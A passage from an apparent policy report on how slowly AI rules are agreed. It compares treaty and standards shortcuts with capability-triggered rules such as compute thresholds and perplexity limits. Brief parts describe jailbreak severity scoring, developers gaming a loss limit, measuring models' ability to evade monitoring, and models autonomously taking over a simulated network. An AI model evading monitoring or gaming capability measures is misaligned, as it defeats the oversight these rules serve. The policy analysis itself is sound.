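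The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects to leaving the decision to a president alone. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process with clear rules.

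### The proposed Manchester Compact

In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, presenting the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) named and outlined the plan on 30 November.

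The "Manchester Compact" would have four parts. People would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. Developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts could check how developers managed those risks. AI would also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

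Few governments would object to these aims, so leaders could probably sign a general version quickly. Both the United States and China accepted similar language at Bletchley. Negotiations will become harder if Britain tries to attach the institute's standards, because members would have to decide which tests count and who may run them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of both countries.

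Independent checking looks like the hardest part. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test. As written, the June directive barred all foreign nationals, including the British officials who had just helped test Fable.

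The schedule is slower than those of 2023 and 2024. If the leaders meet in November 2027, it will be 14 months after Burnham's first announcement, compared with six months for the Seoul commitments. At the current pace, AI time horizons would grow about 15-fold in those 14 months. The commitments would then need time to take effect. The Seoul signatories, for example, had nine months to publish their frameworks.

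Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Banking regulators in London had a similar reason to wait for Washington before applying Basel III. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law. The government is going ahead with a separate cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

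### One government or several

The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released the models, and its directive took effect immediately. No agreement among governments has been nearly as fast. The directive also forced Anthropic to switch off the models in every country. Governments in Europe and Asia had no say in the decision, and their companies lost access without notice.

That reach depends on where the developer is. The United States can withdraw an American model worldwide within hours, but it cannot withdraw a Chinese one, or one that people have already downloaded. For those, it needs other governments to cooperate.

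Acting alone is also less predictable, which average delays don't measure. For example, a government that reviewed every new model for 30 days before release would cause a much longer average delay than one that reviewed nothing but suspended one new model in ten for 18 days, which averages less than two days per model. But a sudden suspension could be more disruptive to a hospital that has built its software around the model, because the hospital can't plan for it as it can for a 30-day wait before release.

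A single government can reverse its rules as quickly as it makes them. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with a signature and lifted the controls on Anthropic by letter. An agreement among governments is harder to cancel because each member would have to leave separately, but its signatories can lose interest while the text remains in place, as happened with the Bletchley Declaration.

Agreement may be most useful for deciding in advance when a government should use its emergency powers. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common severity scale for "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon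 technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things.

A government could publish the score at which it would suspend a model, and other governments could adopt the same score without writing a treaty. Developers would then know what to fix before a release. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models that would be rated on it, or the cloud services that run them, so they have an interest in a scale that makes suspensions rare. Governments would need their own testers to check the scores, and would have to trust one another's testers enough to act on their results.

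## Procedures that shorten drafting and amendment

Governments that want an AI rule to outlast a change of administration could put it in a treaty, but treaties are usually hard to amend. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, faced this problem in the 1960s and largely solved it in 1974 with tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The bodies that write ozone, aviation and technical standards have other shortcuts. Each of these procedures shortens a particular stage of the lag, but none helps much when members disagree about the substance.

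### Making silence count as consent

Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Each needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none got enough. An amendment could fail without opposition if ministries were busy with other things. The number required also rose as more countries joined, so amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

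Governments eventually put the six sets of changes into a new convention, SOLAS 1974. It also needed ratifications and took effect only in May 1980, more than 13 years after the oldest changes were adopted.

The new convention reversed the default for most of its technical annex, so that amendments take effect unless enough parties object. Under the text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it, provided at least a third of all parties are present. The amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or another period of at least one year set by the committee, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objecting parties together have half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months after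 acceptance for every party that did not object.

Suppose a treaty has 150 parties. Under the old rule, an amendment took effect only after 100 governments had completed the paperwork. Under the new rule, 34 votes can be enough to adopt an amendment if only 50 parties attend. It then takes effect unless 51 governments object, or fewer if they have large fleets.

A government that objects does not have to apply the amendment, but other countries can refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject. Objecting therefore puts a country at a disadvantage if its ships visit foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year without losing that recognition.

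Tacit acceptance mainly shortens transposition, by removing the wait for ratifications. Many countries must still write the change into national law, and shipowners need time to refit their ships. Amendments to the convention's articles and general provisions still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

### Why shipping amendments can still take years

IMO puts the usual time from adoption to entry into force at 18 to 24 months. Adding the six months of circulation before adoption, even the fastest SOLAS amendment takes two years. At the current pace, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

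Some amendments take much longer. i-law lists four sets that the committee adopted between May 2016 and May 2018, all with effect from 1 January 2020. The first set took effect more than 43 months after adoption, and the last after only 19. IMO normally brings SOLAS amendments into force together every four years to spare shipyards constant changes, so a draft that narrowly misses one date may have to wait four years for the next.

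This may have happened to the rules for autonomous ships, the part of IMO's work closest to AI. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a plan to adopt a voluntary code in late 2024 and have a mandatory one in force on 1 January 2028. The committee adopted the voluntary code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, after nearly a decade of discussions, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). The mandatory code is now due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

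The voluntary code slipped by less than two years and the mandatory one by four. The four-year cycle may not be the only reason for the longer delay, because IMO also wants to learn from the voluntary code before making it compulsory. Tacit acceptance covers only the last 18 months of the schedule, from adoption in July 2030, so removing that wait would leave most of the delay.

### The dispute over ship emissions

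In April 2025 IMO members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a price on greenhouse gas emissions. They had written it as an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, whose tacit acceptance procedure can take as little as 16 months. They planned to adopt it that October for it to take effect in late 2027.

At the October meeting, some members proposed explicit acceptance instead. According to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, amendments would then have needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world tonnage. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that the draft contained fixed dates that began as soon as the 16 months ended, so under a slower procedure some duties might have applied retroactively.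 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and members adjourned the meeting for a year without voting on the procedure or the framework.

IMO members still had not voted on the Net-Zero Framework by December 2026. They had agreed only on an outline for a new legal text and were now discussing entry into force in 2029 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia were among the countries opposed to a mandatory carbon price, and some delegations also argued that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying members would have to work together afterwards on guidelines and certification.

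BIMCO, a shipping industry association, says tacit acceptance has been the norm for amending both treaties over the past 50 years. It has worked well partly because most amendments were minor and few governments cared enough to object. Because silence counts as acceptance, opponents of an expensive amendment fight it before adoption. A limit on training frontier AI models would probably meet the same resistance as the carbon price. An updated list of tests for a duty that governments had already accepted might pass as easily as a new lifeboat specification.

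### Ozone adjustments and aviation differences

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further than SOLAS because parties cannot opt out of one kind of change, called an adjustment. An adjustment changes the limits on production or use, or the phase-out dates, for chemicals the treaty already covers. The parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

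The parties used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. An adjustment replaced the planned 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991, after about eight months. An amendment added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, and took effect in August 1992, after 25 months. The same governments approved both at the same meeting, so the 17-month difference is a fair estimate of how much time ratification added. The estimate may be a little high, because the amendment also created a fund for developing countries, which gave governments more to consider.

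The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) makes standards easier to adopt by letting countries depart from them openly. Its 36-member council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect, usually after about three months, unless a majority of ICAO's 193 member states disapprove. A state that cannot comply, or prefers its own rule, must notify ICAO of the difference.

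States therefore have little reason to block a standard they cannot meet, but passengers and airlines get less uniform rules, and some states fail to report their differences. Basel's national discretion involves a similar trade-off, except that the Basel Committee has to send reviewers to find out where a country departs from the common rule, whereas other countries can learn this straight away from a filed difference.

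Airlines may need much longer than ICAO's three months to prepare. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO's council took 20 months to adopt a standard requiring airlines to track aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. The standard began to apply in November 2018, three years later. A streamlined procedure had shortened transposition, and most of the lag was the phase-in period.

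### How ISO takes about three years to write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. It writes AI standards with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, in a subcommittee called SC 42. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or customer requires them to.

| Stage | What happens | Usual vote or comment period |
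|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment until they reach consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final vote, skipped if the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO edits and publishes the text | None |

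With one round of comments, the formal periods total 40 to 48 weeks. Projects normally take 18 to 36 months, so experts spend most of that time writing the draft and settling comments, and shorter ballots would help only a little.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, took a little longer than that. It sets out how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI, for example by adopting a policy, assessing risks and assigning responsibility. SC 42 began the project in 2020, national bodies received the enquiry draft around the end of 2022, and ISO published the standard in December 2023. A companion standard for the auditors who certify companies, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025, roughly five years after work on ISO/IEC 42001 began.

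Most of ISO/IEC 42001 was drafted before ChatGPT appeared, but the standard was not obsolete on publication, because it covers a company's procedures and hardly mentions what a model can do. That also makes it less useful to regulators. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out a similar limit of ISO 27001, the information security standard. ISO 27001 governs how a company manages security, while AI rules also need to deal with how a deployed model behaves, and the same model may behave differently on prompts that nobody tried during certification.

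### What ISO's shortcuts leave out

Under the fast-track procedure, a national body or a recognised partner organisation submits an existing standard, which goes straight to the enquiry vote. This skips the working group and the committee stage, where experts from different countries normally build consensus on a draft. National bodies can still reject the text or ask for changes.

The joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology also lets approved outside organisations send their publicly available specifications straight to the enquiry vote. The Linux Foundation used this route for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which became an international standard in 2021.

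ISO also publishes documents of its own under the name "publicly available specification". A simple majority of the responsible committee's voting members can approve one, so the document skips the enquiry and final votes. It expires after three years, though ISO can extend it once for up to three more. ISO used this form in December 2024 for ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles. The expiry date suits a fast-moving subject because the committee has to replace the text or let it lapse.

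A technical report also needs only a simple majority of the committee. It can describe methods or collect experience but cannot contain requirements, so nobody can comply with or violate it. Such documents move faster, and Simcoe's work on internet standards suggests this is because companies have less reason to fight over them.

Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft Word and Excel, is the clearest example of the risks of fast-tracking a standard. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted the text of more than 6,000 pages in December 2006. In the first vote by national bodies, in September 2007, 53% of the participating members approved it, short of the required two-thirds. National bodies had sent about 3,500 comments, and delegates had five days in Geneva to discuss them. The text passed in March 2008, four countries appealed without success, and ISO published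 it that November.

The fast-track procedure took 23 months and still gave Microsoft an advantage. National bodies could correct details, but they were not going to redesign a format that Microsoft's software already used. In AI, the most developed texts on testing and safeguards come mostly from the leading developers, which would have the same advantage if those texts were fast-tracked.

### NIST's zero drafts

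The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public agency, is trying to reduce this advantage by writing the first text itself. In its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, NIST collects comments on a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and plans to submit the result to a standards body as a proposal. People who cannot spend years on a committee can take part by email or by speaking at a listening session.

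NIST offered four topics and chose two for the pilot. The first is how developers should document AI models and datasets. NIST published an outline on this topic in September 2025 and a full draft in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. The second is testing and evaluation, on which NIST had published only an outline by the end of July 2026. The full draft on testing will offer a general framework and will not focus on specific tests.

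The first draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), contains templates that companies can fill in and others can check. It also allows "profiles", which add requirements for a particular purpose without changing the core text. It does not cover complete AI systems or the filters that developers place around a model, because practices for documenting them are less mature. An AI agent combines a model with tools and safeguards, so much of what makes it useful or dangerous falls outside the templates. NIST's decision to leave these out makes sense for a standard that has to rest on established practice, but it means that the newest systems will be covered last.

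NIST took comments on the text until 16 September 2026 and has to revise it before submitting it to the American committee that works with SC 42. That committee must agree to propose it, and SC 42 must agree to take it up. Amironesei and Dunietz say that the usual consensus process will then apply, with NIST as "just one voice among many".

If SC 42 accepted the draft in early 2027 and finished in 18 months, the standard would appear in mid-2028, more than three years after NIST began. ISO/IEC 42001 took about as long, not counting any preparation before 2020. Zero drafts may therefore shorten the official ISO timetable by moving drafting outside it, while leaving the full agreement stage mostly unchanged. They would save more time if NIST had several drafts ready before anyone urgently needed them.

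### Which stages get shorter

| Procedure | Stage it shortens | Step it removes | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance | Transposition | Waiting for ratifications | Agreeing the amendment, refitting ships |
| Ozone adjustments | Transposition | Waiting for ratifications, opt-outs | Agreeing the new limit |
| Aviation standards | Agreement and transposition | Unanimity and ratification | Phase-in, finding unreported differences |
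| ISO fast track | Agreement | Working-group and committee drafting | National vote, use in law |
| ISO specifications and technical reports | Agreement | Enquiry and final votes | Replacing them with a full standard |
| NIST zero drafts | Agreement, if the text is ready early | Starting from a blank page | All the usual votes |

Most of these procedures can also speed up later revision, but none shortens recognition. The treaty procedures mainly help after governments have agreed, while the ISO and NIST procedures help experts agree on a text that no government has to adopt. Moving an AI rule from an ISO fast track into a treaty with tacit acceptance could save time at both stages, if a suitable treaty existed.

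### The case for and against using them for AI

Tacit acceptance can only amend an existing agreement, and the original text must still go through ordinary ratification. That took five and a half years for SOLAS 1974 and about 15 months for the Montreal Protocol. The nearest AI equivalent is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024. Amendments to it take effect only after every party accepts them, which is the slowest rule available. The convention is mostly broad principles, so it may seldom need amending, but it would be poorly suited to technical limits.

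Wasi and colleagues propose avoiding the treaty stage by using machine-readable labels that report a model's bias, energy use and data sources in a standard format, with numbered versions that can change along with the technology. They cite as a precedent the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components for which SPDX is a standard format. It spread after a US executive order and government purchasing rules required suppliers to provide it. A government can change its purchasing rules without asking other countries, and foreign suppliers must follow them if they want the contract. Trout and colleagues similarly want governments to recognise good private standards in guidance or procurement. This would work well for products that governments buy, but it would not put pressure on a developer that does not need their business.

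Wasi and colleagues also recognise the main danger, which is that large companies can capture a standard, tie it to their own tools or make compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. They call for open standards with free reference software and support for poorer countries. Those safeguards would help after publication, but the Office Open XML case suggests that much of a company's influence comes from writing the first draft. A fast track would be safer if the committee had to compare at least two competing texts, although that would use up some of the time saved.

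Faster drafting can also make it harder for companies to choose among standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and says that companies no longer know which ones to follow. Its roadmap for standards bodies puts faster development second, after work to make existing efforts fit together. Faster publication would not help a company that already has to choose among incompatible standards.

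Another objection is that when silence binds a country, its parliament may never debate the change. Few voters mind this for rules about fire doors on ships, but many would mind it for a rule that decided which AI models they could use. Governments could limit tacit acceptance to test methods and reporting formats, and require a domestic vote on anything that restricted a model.

Within those limits, an AI treaty could move faster than SOLAS. The waits in shipping are long largely because owners have to rebuild ships, whereas an AI developer can often adopt a new test within weeks. If circulation and objections each took three months, AI time horizons would roughly triple between a proposal and a binding rule, instead of growing a hundredfold.

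Negotiators would have to decide carefully who could block an amendment. SOLAS lets countries with half of the world's tonnage block one, which protects the states with most at stake. If an AI treaty used shares of computing power in the same way, the United States could probably stop any amendment alone.

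## Rules triggered by measured AI capability

Even under tacit acceptance, someone has to propose each amendment and governments have to adopt it. With a capability threshold, governments or companies agree in advance that specified duties will begin when AI reaches a measured level of capability, so faster progress triggers the duties sooner without a new negotiation. Bank regulation already has rules like this, including the capital conservation buffer, which automatically limits a bank's dividends and bonuses when its capital falls too low. But regulators spent decades agreeing on how to count capital, and there is no comparable agreement on how to measure what an AI model can do.

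### What a trigger rule has to specify

A trigger rule needs a measure, a threshold, a duty that begins at that threshold, and someone to check. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how one company filled in these parts. It is one of the company safety frameworks that the Seoul commitments called for.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI measures a model's ability to attack computer systems. A model reaches the "High" threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a stricter standard. An internal advisory group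 reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

If a new model broke into two of 20 well-protected systems, the result could support either rating, because the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many".

| Rule | Measure | Threshold | Duty that begins | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital conservation buffer | Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | Below 7% | Limit dividends and bonuses | Bank supervisor |
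| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Operations used in training, plus company revenue | 10²⁶ and $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework | State attorney general |
| OpenAI's framework | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | "Critical" | Halt development until safeguards suffice | OpenAI |

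The two laws use numbers that an inspector can check, but those numbers are weak evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI's threshold describes the actual danger but leaves more to judgement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds the same trade-off between accuracy and verifiability in conditions for loosening an agreement. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy such a condition, whatever its purpose.

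### Counting the operations used in training

For a standard language model, a rough formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in its main training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the learned numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 and in Biden's revoked executive order.

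Lawmakers had good reasons to choose this measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it does not depend on anyone's choice of tests, and very large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. For years, larger runs had also produced more capable models.

The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once the computation used to train it reaches 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its reach.

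The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more months. This is close to tacit acceptance and much faster than amending the Act. California's process is slower because a state department only recommends updates each year, starting in 2027, and the legislature has to pass them.

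Efficiency gains weaken both thresholds. Epoch AI uses the term "software efficiency" for reaching the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU threshold. Cutting a threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of such gains.

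Some leading models already fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

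The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, treats the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres, since capable models may soon come from smaller, unmonitored ones. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶.

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. Both laws count the computation used for reinforcement learning and other later training, but not the computation used to run the model in these ways. The same model could therefore be harmless when run with little computation and dangerous when run with a lot, while the training total that regulators check stays the same.

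### How quickly tests wear out

Testing a model directly avoids the problem of efficiency gains, but tests stop being informative once models pass them. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

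A duty set to begin at a score of 50% would have worked, because it would have taken effect during those 14 months. But regulators could not have used the same test for a second, higher threshold, since the current score is only 2.4 points short of perfect. ISO usually takes longer than 14 months to write a standard, so a standard that named this test could have been useless by the time it was published.

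AI capability can also rise too suddenly for a series of thresholds to take effect one at a time. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. A regulator who had planned a light duty at 20% success and a strict one at 80% would have had to impose both at once. The test conditions favoured the models, which had no safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

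A rule can outlast its tests if it refers to a scale instead of a single benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, so harder tests can replace those that have become too easy. The index's operators have to run some of the same models on the old and new tests to connect the scores. Whoever chooses the new tests can affect when the rule's duties begin, even if the threshold stays the same.

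### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

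Counting expected capabilities lets duties begin before the danger arrives, which helps when measurements take months. But the trigger then depends heavily on the company's own forecast. METR found in a November review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration of AI progress. At the current pace, AI time horizons grow by almost 80% in three months, so a company that underestimates its progress for that long can start a duty much too late.

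METR published its own assessment of the speed-up five days before Anthropic's statement. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped, although nothing public shows that it caused the decision. The terms of the assessment limited that scrutiny. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it, so full publication would not have settled every question.

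*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself.

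### Perplexity as a shared limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would apply to every leading developer and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

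Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss.

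Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI tests this on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small differences in loss or perplexity can therefore accompany very large differences in ability.

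Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Altman and Brockman's proposal still lacks several parts of a working rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

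Comparing companies' losses would also take some work, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 110 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.71, and a limit of 0.75 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference, provided both companies use the same passage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

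### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

He mainly objects that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal gives the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

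| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He adds that OpenAI's losses have been falling again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow progress more now than it would have in 2024.

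Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit. They normally want a good score, but a limit gives them a reason to want a bad one. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never produces it. A single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the developer's code and training data, and some would be hard to tell apart from honest changes in method.

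The third objection is Kaplan's warning, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that developers would instead put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure, as METR's work at Anthropic showed for the research speedup. They could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI self-improvement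 among Amodei's principles for legislation.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would be easier for developers to correct an imperfect limit later than to start without one. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If governments loosened it, or one company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in ability.

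### Which delays disappear and which move

Trigger rules save the most time after the first agreement. If a law contains three thresholds, the second and third take effect when AI reaches them, without new negotiations or legislation. If each threshold were set at eight times the previous time horizon, a new set of duties would begin about every 11 months at the current pace of AI progress. By comparison, the Basel Committee took almost six years to replace Basel I.

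The first agreement may take longer, because governments have to accept future duties without knowing what they will cost. But governments may find it easier to agree on a capability level that no developer has reached, as the Basel Committee agreed on rules for crypto-assets while banks held few of them. That advantage is disappearing for AI cyberattacks and AI-accelerated research, where companies say they have already passed their own thresholds.

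Under these rules, people would dispute measurements rather than whether a problem exists. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 hours, but the top of its range is 66 hours. A duty that began at 24 hours would apply at the top of the range but not at the central estimate. Drafters should decide in advance which figure counts, and for serious dangers they should probably use the top of the range. Developers would then have a reason to help build better tests, because a more precise result could spare them an unnecessary duty.

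Loosening a limit is harder to automate than imposing one. Finke examined treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the environment and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had met its goal. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. This is realistic given how little anyone knows now, but it postpones the hardest negotiation. Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is slightly longer than the time horizon currently takes to double.

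How much time a trigger rule saves also depends on whether the duty applies while the measurement is in dispute. If the duty takes effect only once everyone accepts the measurement, a developer can gain months by challenging the test. If it applies in the meantime, the developer has a reason to settle quickly, as Anthropic did under the American export controls of June 2026.
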